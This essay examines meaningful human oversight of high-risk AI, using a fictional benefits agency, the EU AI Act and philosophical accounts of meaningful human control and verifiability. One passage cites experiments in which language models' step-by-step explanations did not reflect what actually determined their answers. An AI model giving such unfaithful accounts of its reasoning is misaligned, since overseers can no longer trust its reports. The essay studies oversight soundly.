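# Meaningful Human Oversight of High-Risk AI and the Independence of Verification

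## Human oversight, decision points and the claim at issue

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means the arrangements by which people monitor an AI system, review its outputs, and can reject those outputs or stop the system. Legislators and ethicists call for it mainly when the AI is high-risk, meaning that its errors can seriously harm a person's health, safety, liberty, livelihood or rights. Unlike software that recommends songs, software that looks for bleeding in brain scans or helps decide who receives unemployment benefit is high-risk.

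The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses the same phrase for a legal category defined by a list. *Annex III* of the Act names eight areas, from biometrics and critical infrastructure to policing, asylum and the courts, and particular uses within each. One entry covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. According to *Recital 58*, this is because people who claim such benefits usually depend on them and have little power against the office that pays. A system can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. In the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, a system that only recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit is still high-risk, while one that only routes the application to the right office is not. Article 14 requires more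 than a person's presence, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets it to mean that a person must be able to override the output. These duties were postponed and will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027.

A human presence is easy to arrange and, on its own, worth little. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework by researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, judge oversight by its results: it works to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. They warn that a bad arrangement can create an illusion of control, in which people carry the responsibility for harm without the means to prevent it. (Philosophical theories of meaningful human control start from a related worry, that nobody can fairly answer for the outcome.)

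Such cases seem to lack a way to check the system's output against something that does not share its errors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) come close to this idea in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, which discusses AI agents, systems that carry out many steps of a task on their own. They hold that a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if that person can "independently see into the loop". How demanding this requirement is depends on which decisions someone has to check and on what "independently" means.

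### The decision point

The decision point is the moment when a person or a procedure accepts, changes or rejects an AI output, before the output affects anyone. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, regards oversight at this stage as potentially the most consequential kind. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes it as the stage when an operator can still review what the system has done and intervene before harm occurs.

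In a fictional example, a benefits agency uses an AI system to assess 10,000 claims. The system reads each file and recommends that the agency pay or refuse. It is wrong on 500 claims (5%), recommending refusal for some people who qualify and payment for some who do not. An official reviews each assessment before the agency sends its decision letter. This set-up is close to the Commission's example of a high-risk system.

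Here the decision point falls between the system's recommendation and the letter, and it need not be brief. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) sort the kinds of human involvement by their causal role and point out that elapsed time is not what matters. If the agency holds back a week's decisions until someone has reviewed the whole batch, that person can still intervene in time. If the letters go out first, the review comes too late for this month's decisions and can only improve next month's.

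Human oversight can relate to that moment in three ways. In the invented agency, the official must approve each output before the claimant hears anything. Baum and Laux call this position a "gate". The agency could instead let the system send its decisions by default while the official monitors them and stops any that look wrong, which makes the official a "switch". Or the managers could set limits in advance, such as letting the system grant claims on its own but never refuse one, and revise those limits as results come in. Baum and Laux call this form of control "anticipatory", and under it nobody oversees the individual decisions.

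An influential scale of automation levels from 2000 puts a computer that acts if the human approves one step below a computer that gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that this step from approving to monitoring is a change of kind. If an official at the agency falls ill, every decision stops when approval is required but goes through when the official only has a veto.

Much of the literature describes these relations in terms of loops, but the terminology is inconsistent. Approvers are "in the loop" and monitors are "on the loop". There are at least two terms for the people who set objectives and limits. The European Commission's 2019 expert guidelines used "human-in-command", according to a law firm's summary, Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "over the loop"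 and includes the review of aggregate performance. Even the familiar terms vary in meaning. In the 2019 guidelines, "in the loop" meant that a human can intervene in every decision cycle, whereas for Baum and Laux it means that no decision comes out without a human. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) would drop the metaphor for decision systems. They complain that "human in the loop" has become a phrase that reassures the public while leaving open what the human does.

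Baum and Laux define "oversight" even more strictly. For them, an overseer stands outside the process and is prepared and able to correct it, and someone who must click "approve" on every case but exercises no judgement does not qualify. In ordinary usage, that person is still an overseer of a sort. Baum and Laux's warning applies under either definition, because a person's place in the process determines what they could stop, but not whether they would notice anything worth stopping.

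Human overseers may also lack the practical means to intervene. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each received. Its advisers had the authority to override the sorting. According to the EDPS, this authority had little effect because the advisers had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and because some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

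Oversight can also happen away from the decision point. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-written report on one patient, from systemic oversight, such as a designer watching for a decline in accuracy over many patients and retraining the system. They add a compliance layer, whose staff enforce legal and contractual duties. For verification, the important distinction is between a case-level check, which tests one output before it takes effect, and a system-level check, which tests the system's performance over many cases, before or during its use.

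### Approving and verifying

Approving an output means letting it take effect, while verifying it means testing it against evidence or a standard that does not derive from it. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance for hospitals from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), describes a nurse who holds up a syringe and a vial and asks a colleague, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" A colleague who looks and nods has approved the dose, but they already knew from the question what they were supposed to find. To verify the dose, the colleague would go back to the prescriber's order, work out the amount without knowing the first nurse's result, and only then compare it with the syringe.

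Both acts produce a second signature, so an institution can easily mistake one for the other. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* reports observational data showing that nurses carried out more than 90% of the double checks, but only about 1% of checks were fully independent. In most of them, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse, and such checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's wards, helps to explain this pattern. The rule required two signatures, people and time were short, and some nurses saw no point in re-checking a familiar drug for a familiar patient. One said, "It was right on Wednesday, it's still right today." That is no doubt true on most days, but a check that relies on this assumption cannot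 detect a wrong dose.

The official at the benefits agency might read the system's summary of the file, find it coherent and sign. Or the official might open the employer's record and the bank statements, apply the eligibility rules, and compare the result with the recommendation. The agency's statistics may not show which method the official used. Suppose 500 of 10,000 assessments are wrong, and the official upholds 9,500 and overturns 500. The official could have found every error, or could have overturned 500 sound assessments and upheld all 500 wrong ones.

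The same ambiguity appears in real figures. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS cites this figure in questioning whether the officers were exercising their own judgement. The question is fair, but it can't be answered from the agreement rate without knowing how often the system was wrong and whether the officers departed from its recommendations in those cases.

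A high volume of decisions pushes people towards approving without verifying. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" among people who use AI agents: the agent asks for permission so often that the user stops paying close attention to what they permit. Proper oversight would require the user to assess each decision point as an expert in the task, with the agent's plan and earlier actions in mind. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites a report by Google that AI now generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it. The figure doesn't show how much of the code anyone tested, and the paper argues that verification is already falling behind output. It adds that verification depends on reference information, which diligence cannot replace. However diligent the official is, without an employer's record to open they can only reread the summary.

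### Two senses of "independent"

People who call a check independent may mean either of two things. A check has error independence if the checker is no more likely to miss the system's own errors than comparable errors from another source. It has organisational independence if the checker is free from the control, money and interests of those whose work is under review. Baum and Laux use the word both ways within a few pages, once for a human judgement formed without the system's help and once for an overseer at a different level of the organisation.

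A check can have one property without the other. An outside auditor with no tie to the agency has organisational independence, but if they rely on the AI's summaries, they may repeat every error in them. An official who works from the original documents may catch those errors but still face a manager who wants the backlog gone. There was similar pressure in Robodebt, the Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019 and matched tax data against the income that welfare recipients had reported. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing its debt notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, under performance targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

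### Three claims

The idea that oversight needs independent verification can mean at least three things, and they differ a good deal in what they would cost.

1. Someone must independently verify every high-risk decision before it takes effect. Proof that such checks stop serious errors which nothing else would stop in time counts for this claim, and proof that checking everything turns the checks into a formality counts against it.
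2. Every high-risk decision must be independently verifiable: the evidence, time, skill and authority for a check must be there at the decision point, whether or not anyone uses them. This claim gains support if oversight fails where those means are missing, and loses it if some systems protect people well although nobody could check their individual outputs in time.
3. Only the system as a whole needs an independent check. In its favour would be evidence that tests and audits over many cases find and cure the errors that matter, and against it, evidence that individuals suffer serious wrongs which no later audit repairs.

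A duty to verify every decision presupposes that every decision can be verified. But an agency could make every decision verifiable without imposing that duty, for example by giving the official access to the employer's records and having the official open them only for doubtful claims. Case-level checks are compatible with system-level audits, but anyone who claims that audits alone are enough has to reject both the demand that every decision be verifiable and the demand that every decision be verified.

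None of the three is obviously right. ISMP supports independent double checks but recommends against using them for every high-risk task, or even for every high-alert drug. Lack of time is a recurring theme in studies of failed checks, and ISMP expects a few checks at the most vulnerable points to do more good than many spread everywhere. This is evidence against verifying every decision, but it applies only partly to the benefits agency. A hospital has barcode scanners, computer alerts and several professionals between the prescription and the patient, while the agency's official may be the last person to see the file.

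The EDPS accepts that auditing a sample of decisions may be the only practical option when volume is high, but it notes that errors outside the sample may go unnoticed and that the audit comes after the decisions have taken effect. By then, a claimant whom the system wrongly refused may have missed a rent payment.

Universal verifiability seems moderate but also has difficult cases. Baum and Laux mention automatic emergency braking in cars, which acts too fast for any driver to correct. Someone can adjust its sensitivity beforehand, and engineers can test it over many trials, but nobody can verify a particular decision to brake before the car brakes. Anyone who wants to keep such brakes must either explain why they are an exception or stop requiring that every decision be verifiable.

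## Meaningful human control and what each account asks of the overseer

Meaningful human control is enough control that an outcome depends on human reasons and a person can fairly bear responsibility for it. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), credits the British organisation Article 36 with coining the phrase, and *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces it to the organisation's 2013 report on British weapon systems. In 2014 it was a central theme of UN talks on autonomous weapons. Supporters and critics of these weapons could both endorse it, and it still has no agreed definition.

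Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for delegates to those talks, start from two premises: that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that someone who simply presses a "fire" button on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", has no substantive control. Article 36's summary page of the same title (2016) lists the requirements for control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, and somebody must be accountable. The user needs accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the context of use, and must be able to intervene in time.

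Meaningful control depends heavily on where the user's information comes from. Suppose the official at the fictional benefits agency is trained to use its AI system and understands it very well. She knows roughly how often it errs and on what kinds of claims, and she can overrule it. But her screen shows only the system's own summary of each case. In one case the system misreads a monthly wage of €1,090 as €1,900, which puts the claimant over the income limit. The summary gives the wrong figure, applies the rules to it correctly and recommends refusal, so nothing in it looks odd to her.

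This official knows what the system does and what her signature will do, so she is not the button-presser whom Roff and Moyes describe. Yet she is no more likely to notice the misread payslip than someone who signs without reading. A requirement of accurate information is a reason to give her a second source, but it can be met without one, because a reliable machine can supply accurate information about most cases by itself.

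### Tracking and tracing

The concept soon moved beyond weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that transport accidents, healthcare and the abuse of personal data can affect people's lives as much as military operations do. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, record that researchers have since discussed meaningful human control over surgical robots, medical diagnosis and content moderation.

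Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing, which they adapt from a theory of moral responsibility. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who cannot go outside to rescue someone, for example, may see the reason to help, but the phobia stops them from acting on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this theory to machines by treating an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act.

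Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The account bases this sense of "responds" on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have changed with the facts. The system would therefore register children at a target if, and only if, children were there. Its behaviour must also change when the facts give its users different reasons. The account's example of failure is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies without error, but was in fact detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

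Tracing means that the system's actions lead back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who meets two requirements. This person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. They also understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects, and in that sense they endorse the system as their own way of acting. The same person must meet both requirements, and nobody does so if the programmers know the machine's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine.

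Neither condition requires a person to verify each decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person can control an outcome without being close to it in space or time, so they reject the demand of some critics of autonomous weapons that a human operator decide on every attack shortly before it happens. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) develops a version of control that happens wholly in advance, modelled on the directives in which patients state what doctors may do once they can no longer decide for themselves. Commanders would study a fast system in slowed-down simulations, then authorise a range of future actions. Any checking would happen before deployment, when there is time for it.

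Tracking is more demanding for the system as a whole. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that a system must be responsive "demonstrably and verifiably", and the husky case suggests what this involves. The classifier would have scored perfectly on more photographs of the same kind. To expose the fault, someone has to photograph huskies in snow and wolves on grass, and label each picture by looking at the animal. This checks the whole system against a standard that does not derive from its output, and it is hard to see how anyone could demonstrate tracking without such a check.

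Their account also gives users a duty to check their own situation. Van den Hoven's example is a pilot, who must establish before take-off whether he will be able to do what he ought to do in the cockpit, or have others inspect it for him. If he neglects this and later cannot avoid a collision, he is responsible because he failed to check. Designers must not make these checks impossible or unduly difficult. The benefits official has a similar duty to ask, before her first case, whether she will be able to catch wrongful refusals from a summary. If she sees that she won't and says nothing, she shares responsibility for the refusals that follow, but if she objects and her managers overrule her, responsibility moves to them.

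The agency could still satisfy both conditions when it refuses the claimant with the misread payslip. Tracking requires only a reasonable level of reliability, and the official's knowledge of the system satisfies tracing. On this account, a system can be under meaningful human control and still treat a person unjustly in a way that nobody at the decision point could have noticed.

Philosophers disagree about whether explanations from AI systems would help. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses a hypothetical case from Baum and colleagues. Herbert, a human-resources executive, rejects an applicant because an accredited hiring system recommended doing so. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good grounds to trust it and no access to its reasoning. Baum and his co-authors conclude that he is not directly responsible for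 the discrimination, and they want such systems to give reasons as human experts do. Santoni de Sio, whom Kozlovski quotes, replies that explainability is neither necessary nor sufficient for closing gaps in responsibility.

The payslip shows why an explanation is not sufficient. An accurate explanation of the refusal would be that a monthly income of €1,900 exceeds the limit. This would describe the system's reasoning correctly but misstate the claimant's income. Herbert would gain more from an explanation, since an honest one would reveal the bias. Explanations can expose bad reasons, but the official needs the document itself to discover a false fact.

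Kozlovski's own criticism of the framework is that reasons often fail to pick out one best option. His example, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is a choice between careers in law and as a clarinettist, where neither is better but they are not equally good either. This also limits what verification can do. Someone can look up whether a claimant earned €1,090 or €1,900, but there may be no such answer to whether another claimant's hardship is grave enough for a discretionary payment. If two careful officials disagree about the hardship, that does not necessarily mean either has made an error.

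### Ability, authority and responsibility

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a Delft group of engineers, designers and philosophers that includes van den Hoven, wanted conditions that developers could build to. They work with two examples, automated cars and software that scores job applicants' video interviews, and arrive at four properties:

1. The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain": a statement of the situations in which it can work and, on moral grounds, ought to work. The AI stays inside it.
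2. People and AI have compatible representations of the task, the context and each other's limits. In hiring, applicants, employer and software need to mean the same thing by "teamwork".
3. The people who are responsible have the ability and authority to control the system.
4. Explicit links run between the AI's actions and human decisions. People who make a morally significant decision know at the time that they are responsible for it, and anyone who later investigates an outcome can find the decisions behind it.

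The third property matters most for verification. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take from earlier work on human-machine systems the rule that a person's authority should not exceed their ability, and that their responsibility should not exceed their authority:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Ability includes the means to acquire and analyse the relevant information, and the time to use it. An employer who received the scores only after the selection ended would have no control over the selection. A manager with the final say over whom to hire may also lack the ability to use that authority if they only sign off on the software's recommendations.

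The benefits official has the authority to reject a false income figure but lacks the ability to recognise one. The agency could correct this mismatch by giving her access to the payslips. It could instead reduce her responsibility, for example with a written policy that the head of the department answers for misread documents and she answers only for misapplied rules. That would be fairer to her, and it might satisfy the inequality, provided that the head of the department has the means to find and correct such errors across the system, but the claimant would still receive the letter of refusal. So the property entails verifiability at the decision point only if the agency holds the official responsible for the correctness of each decision. Agencies often want to do this, in which case they should give her access to the file.

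The fourth property is no substitute. A complete log would let an investigator find out who approved the refusal and which software version misread the payslip, but only once somebody had a reason to investigate.

### Knowing enough to prevent harm

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the view that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They use "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms, and define an overseer as effective if and only if four conditions hold. Causal power is the power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the risks are and which action would reduce them. Self-control is the capacity to decide on a course of action and follow it through. Fitting intentions are intentions to reduce the risks while giving other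 people's interests suitable weight.

Causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues summarize their definition as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An overseer can meet each of these conditions to a greater or lesser degree, and is effective when they meet them well enough for the context.

The EDPS adopts these conditions in slightly different words and describes failures in which each one was missing. When England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. In the EDPS's view, Robodebt's staff had the power and the understanding to override its notices but lacked fitting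 intentions. The Polish employment advisers are most like the official with the summary, because they received the algorithm's results in a form that made it hard to judge whether those results were right for the person concerned.

Sterz and colleagues discuss "independent thinking" as one of many things that can improve epistemic access, along with training, domain expertise and a well-designed job, but they do not list independence among the conditions. They worry about anchoring. A judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant tends to selectively notice information that fits it. They mention blind review as one remedy, in which the reviewer reaches a judgement before seeing the system's answer.

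Of the conditions discussed here, epistemic access still comes closest to entailing verifiability, though how close depends on the kind of error. If the system had read the payslip correctly but compared the wage with last year's income limit, the official could discover the error from the summary, because she knows the current limit and can do the comparison herself. She could not discover a misread wage this way, because the only figure she has is the system's. If misread documents are among the risks she is there to reduce, "sufficient knowledge" has to include some access to the documents. Sterz and colleagues come close to saying this when they object that Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act covers overseers' ability to interpret a system's output but leaves out the input, which can be just as important.

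In its 2025 paper, the EDPS defines human oversight as "meaningful" if it is active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions and is more than a formality. It separately defines "effective" oversight as having a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, above all by preventing or reducing harm. The two definitions overlap considerably, and both judge oversight by its results and leave open how the overseer achieves them.

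Improving a fairly accurate system is harder than it sounds. Where there are only two possible decisions, reversing one corrects it if it was wrong and spoils it if it was right. If an overseer reverses *k* decisions, and a share *p* of those were wrong, the number of errors changes by

*k*(1 − *p*) − *kp* = *k*(1 − 2*p*)

so errors fall only if *p* is above one half. At the invented agency 500 of 10,000 recommendations are wrong. An official who reversed 500 at random would correct about 25 and spoil about 475, which would leave 950 errors. The threshold changes if some errors are worse than others. An agency that thinks a wrongful refusal four times as bad as a wrongful payment should want its official to reverse a refusal whenever the chance that it is wrong is above one in five.

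The official understands the system well enough to know how often it goes wrong, but without evidence from the file she cannot identify the claimants it has wronged. Suppose she knows that it misreads one in ten payslips from a certain employer. Any single refusal that rests on such a payslip has a 10% chance of error from this cause, which is too low to justify a reversal even at the generous threshold. It would be sensible to check the payslip, but she cannot open it.

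Still, the EDPS definition does not require anyone to verify every decision independently, or even to be able to. An official could improve the overall quality of decisions by catching only misapplied rules and contradictory summaries, and her oversight would then be meaningful in the EDPS's sense even if she missed every misread payslip. The definition does imply a check on the official, because to know whether she improves decisions, someone has to compare a sample of them, before and after her review, with the facts.

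### What the person is there to do

People also want a human involved for reasons other than preventing errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish several roles for that person. The person may correct the system or take over when it fails, justify the decision, protect the dignity of the people it affects, or carry the liability when something goes wrong. A person can also serve as friction, slowing an automated process down, or as a "warm body" whose presence preserves a job.

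Only some of these roles need independence. An official who corrects errors of fact needs a source of information other than the system, but one who serves only as friction does not. For example, a rule that an official must hold every refusal for two days before it goes out would give a claimant time to send in a missing document, even if the official never read the file.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that some forms of legal responsibility, such as strict liability, require only fairly simple causal control. The agency's director could sign a statement that the agency will compensate anyone the system wrongly refuses, and could keep that promise without checking a single case. Criminal responsibility, however, usually requires knowledge, intention and opportunity. On their view, it would be unfair to blame the official personally for the misread payslip, and a court might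 well refuse to do so.

Respect for the claimant may not need a second source of evidence either. A person who explains the refusal face to face, listens and is courteous has shown respect, even if they could not have found the error. Some philosophers think a decision-maker must also give reasons they personally endorse. In practice, the conversation may still reveal the error, because the claimant knows what they earned.

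An institution can therefore appoint a person for one purpose and take credit for serving another. If the official's real function is to give the claimant someone to talk to, her presence is not evidence that the agency catches errors. The EDPS quotes a warning from Crootof, Kaminski and Price that combining people and machines can "all too easily foster the worst of both worlds", with human slowness and bias added to the machine's inflexibility.

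### Whether people have the ability

All these accounts describe what an overseer would need, but people may not be able to meet those requirements. Ben Green makes this case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and found that they rely on human discretion over algorithms. As Sterz and colleagues summarise the criticism, there is little evidence that people can do what such policies expect. People accept wrong outputs and override right ones, and remedies such as training and confidence scores have inconsistent effects. The promise of oversight can also make a flawed system look legitimate. Green would shift the burden of proof to institutions, which should have evidence that people can oversee a particular system before relying on them as a safeguard.

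The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that organisations install automatic control because it does a job better than the operator, but then ask the operator to monitor whether it is working. In a passage that the EDPS quotes, she concluded that nobody can check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the computer's decisions seem acceptable, and so has "an impossible task".

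Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed, but they warn against rejecting human oversight altogether. In some studies human operators did identify automated errors, and researchers are learning what helps them do so. In one promising design, the machine proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed minimum probability. If the set has a single member, the machine decides. Otherwise a person chooses from the set, and on certain tasks people chose more accurately this way than without the restriction. However, the design limits the person's independence, since they can't correct the machine when the right answer is missing from the set. In effect, Sterz and colleagues reply to Green that when oversight fails under bad conditions, this is a reason to improve the conditions.

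This reply is compatible with Green's demand for evidence in advance, which seems right in any case, since an agency that improves its officials' conditions should still find out whether they catch more errors. How good the reply is depends on what the overseer lacks. The official with the summary lacks a payslip, which she is well able to read and her managers could let her see. Bainbridge's operator has a different problem, because no person could do the task in the time available. Other outputs are hard to check because they predict something that hasn't happened yet. In 2017 police in Durham, England, began to use a tool that classed suspects as low, moderate or high risk of reoffending, and the EDPS reports that officers frequently followed it. An officer with unlimited time and full access to the suspect's records could check the facts that went into the classification, but no record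 could yet show whether the suspect would reoffend.

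## Verifiability at the decision point and the duty to preserve it

Verifying an output requires something outside it to compare it with. The fictional benefits agency can check the misread wage against the payslip, and a doctor might check a diagnosis against a biopsy, but the officers in Durham had nothing to check a suspect's risk class against.

A payslip is of little use if the person at the decision point can't access it. *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2022) calls a user "epistemically dependent" on a system if it is difficult for them to verify its outputs independently, so dependence is a matter of degree. Recruiters who use HireVue, which scores recorded job interviews, could in principle watch the recordings, but they don't realistically have time, so in practice they rely on the score.

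### What counts as checking

Reading an explanation can help a person verify an AI system's answer, but it is not itself verification. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok (2023) tries to explain why people working with AI systems that explained their advice often made no better decisions than the person or the system alone. Fok theorizes that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In many of the situations studied, the explanations did not allow this, and Fok argues that most tasks do not allow easy verification whatever the method of explanation.

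Suppose the benefits official asks why the system recommends refusal. The explanation might be that income was the most important factor, which describes the system's reasoning but doesn't help her check the recommendation. If the explanation is instead that the system took an income of €1,900 from the payslip on page 14 of the file, with a link to the page, she can open the payslip and see within a minute that the claimant earns €1,090.

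A language model's explanation of its own output may also be inaccurate. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a preprint about policing, cites experiments by Turpin and colleagues (2023) in which models' step-by-step accounts of their reasoning frequently did not reflect what had determined the answer. An officer who reads a risk summary therefore can't tell whether the accompanying justification is the real basis for the assessment or merely plausible.

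Buijsman and Veluwenkamp give explanations more credit. They count an explanation method as independent verification if it is not part of the original algorithm, such as a map of the areas in an image that influenced the result. Such a map could show that a classifier relied on the snow rather than the animal. But they accept that the map adds no outside evidence, and they imagine an algorithm that chooses between two answers by flipping a coin. Its user can understand it completely and still not know whether the answer is right.

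Asking the system again is an even weaker check. If the official runs the claim a second time and the system again reads €1,900, she learns only that it is consistent, and it would also be consistent if it misread every payslip of that design. She would learn more from a different figure, since at most one of the two can be correct, but she would need the payslip to find out which, if either, is.

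Redoing the work can verify an answer if whoever does it hasn't relied on that answer. But it takes a lot of work and is often unnecessary. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, whereas checking 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. Similarly, looking up one wage is much quicker than reassessing the whole claim. When two full assessments disagree, someone still has to go back to the documents to see which is wrong.

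Sometimes a person can test an output without any direct evidence about the case. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp describe how, in 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov's early-warning system reported with the highest level of certainty that the United States had launched five missiles. Ground radar showed nothing, but it would not have detected a real attack that early either. Petrov had at most 25 minutes. After five, he decided that it was probably a false alarm, partly because he distrusted the system and partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The sensors had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov could not verify the alarm as the official can verify a wage, but he had relevant knowledge that did not come from the system.

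### An argument for keeping decisions verifiable

The moral case for verifiability has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Whoever imposes a serious burden on a person must be able to answer for it with reasons.
2. An AI output is not such a reason until a person stands behind it.
3. A person can stand behind an output only if they could have discovered that it was wrong.
4. To discover this, they need evidence beyond the output.
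5. Therefore, anyone who uses AI to impose serious burdens must keep its outputs verifiable.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, defend something close to the first premise. They hold that people who take part in high-stakes decisions have a duty to justify them with first-order reasons, which are reasons about the case itself, such as what the claimant earns. The system's past reliability is only a second-order reason, a reason to trust a source. They think that, where fundamental interests are at stake, someone who followed an output despite seeing evidence against it cannot justify doing so only by saying that the system has generally been right. Their argument is about people who have seen contrary evidence. The argument above extends the duty to the official who has only a summary and has seen no such evidence.

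In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, the philosopher Dina Babushkina argues that a decision-maker has an obligation to evaluate an AI output as a reason for acting before making the decision. She criticizes debates about responsibility for AI for concentrating on who is to blame once harm has occurred. In her example, you are deciding whether to adopt an animal you can't see, and your only information is the output of a classifier that distinguishes dogs from wolves. You could resolve to take the blame if the animal turns out to be a wolf, or you could try to make sure that you don't bring a wolf home. Only the second attitude protects your children. Babushkina concludes that accountability presupposes this evaluation, because nobody can give a satisfactory account of reasons they never considered. In her example, you evaluate the output by finding out how the classifier works,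 though in most real cases it would be simpler to examine the animal itself.

The second premise comes from *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025). Many philosophers believe that machines cannot be morally responsible for what they do, and worry that this may leave nobody responsible. Sparrow and Flenady argue that a similar gap affects what machines appear to tell us. They rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who treats assertion as an action by which the speaker commits to defending a claim with reasons and acting consistently with it. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but makes no move to leave, hasn't grasped what the words commit them to. If a machine can't be responsible for anything, it can't take on such commitments, so it can't testify. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that its output is worthless as evidence unless a human being vouches for it.

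"Worthless" seems too strong, as another of Brandom's examples suggests. A parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" in front of red things is a kind of measuring instrument. Brandom allows that we can infer from the squawk that something red is there, as we can from a photocell. Sparrow and Flenady accept this and reply that whoever draws the inference is responsible for it. So an output can be evidence without anyone's endorsement, but it isn't an answer to a claimant who asks why the agency refused her. An official's reply that the machine said so isn't an answer either. Following the philosopher John McDowell, Sparrow and Flenady say that this reply excuses the official but doesn't justify what she asserts.

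This weaker version of the premise does not depend on Brandom's controversial theory of meaning. Other philosophers think AI outputs do have meaningful content. Even if they are right, somebody at the agency can be called to a hearing, unlike the system.

The fourth premise needs two small corrections. It must allow that an official can sometimes discover that something is wrong from the output alone, for example when a summary gives the claimant's income as €1,090 in one line and €1,900 in another. "Evidence" must also include background knowledge like Petrov's. With those changes, the premise is hard to dispute.

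The argument depends mostly on the third premise. That premise draws support from the case of an official who sees only the system's summary and would have signed the refusal whatever plausible income it gave. Her signature doesn't depend on what the claimant earns, so it adds no evidence that the system's figure is correct. It would also be unfair to treat her as having vouched for the figure. Sparrow and Flenady warn that institutions may hold people responsible for claims that they did not, or even could not, stand behind.

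### Thermometers, experts and reliable machines

People routinely act on thermometer readings without checking them, and nobody thinks a nurse who does so is neglecting her duty. One reply is that the reading is verifiable even though she doesn't verify it. She can use another thermometer, or notice that a patient with a reading of 41°C is sitting up and eating breakfast. On this view, the example counts against a duty to verify but not against a duty to preserve verifiability.

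But suppose she is on an expedition with only one thermometer and an unconscious patient. She could still reasonably trust the thermometer, because the manufacturer has tested thermometers of that type against a known standard. Sparrow and Flenady concede as much for AI. People who vouch for a machine usually need some way of assessing whether it works properly, but not always a complete explanation of how it works. It may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgement has observed the machine to be reliable over time. This undermines the third premise, at least as a claim about individual outputs, because a person can vouch for a whole class of outputs without being able to check a particular one.

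However, such a person can honestly give only limited assurance. The benefits agency's head of testing might truthfully say that the system is right on 95% of claims, but this refusal could still be wrong. If the claimant wants to know why the agency thinks she earns €1,900, the success rate is a poor answer. By contrast, the maker of the nurse's thermometer can vouch that nearly every reading is within a fraction of a degree, which is close enough for any decision the nurse has to make.

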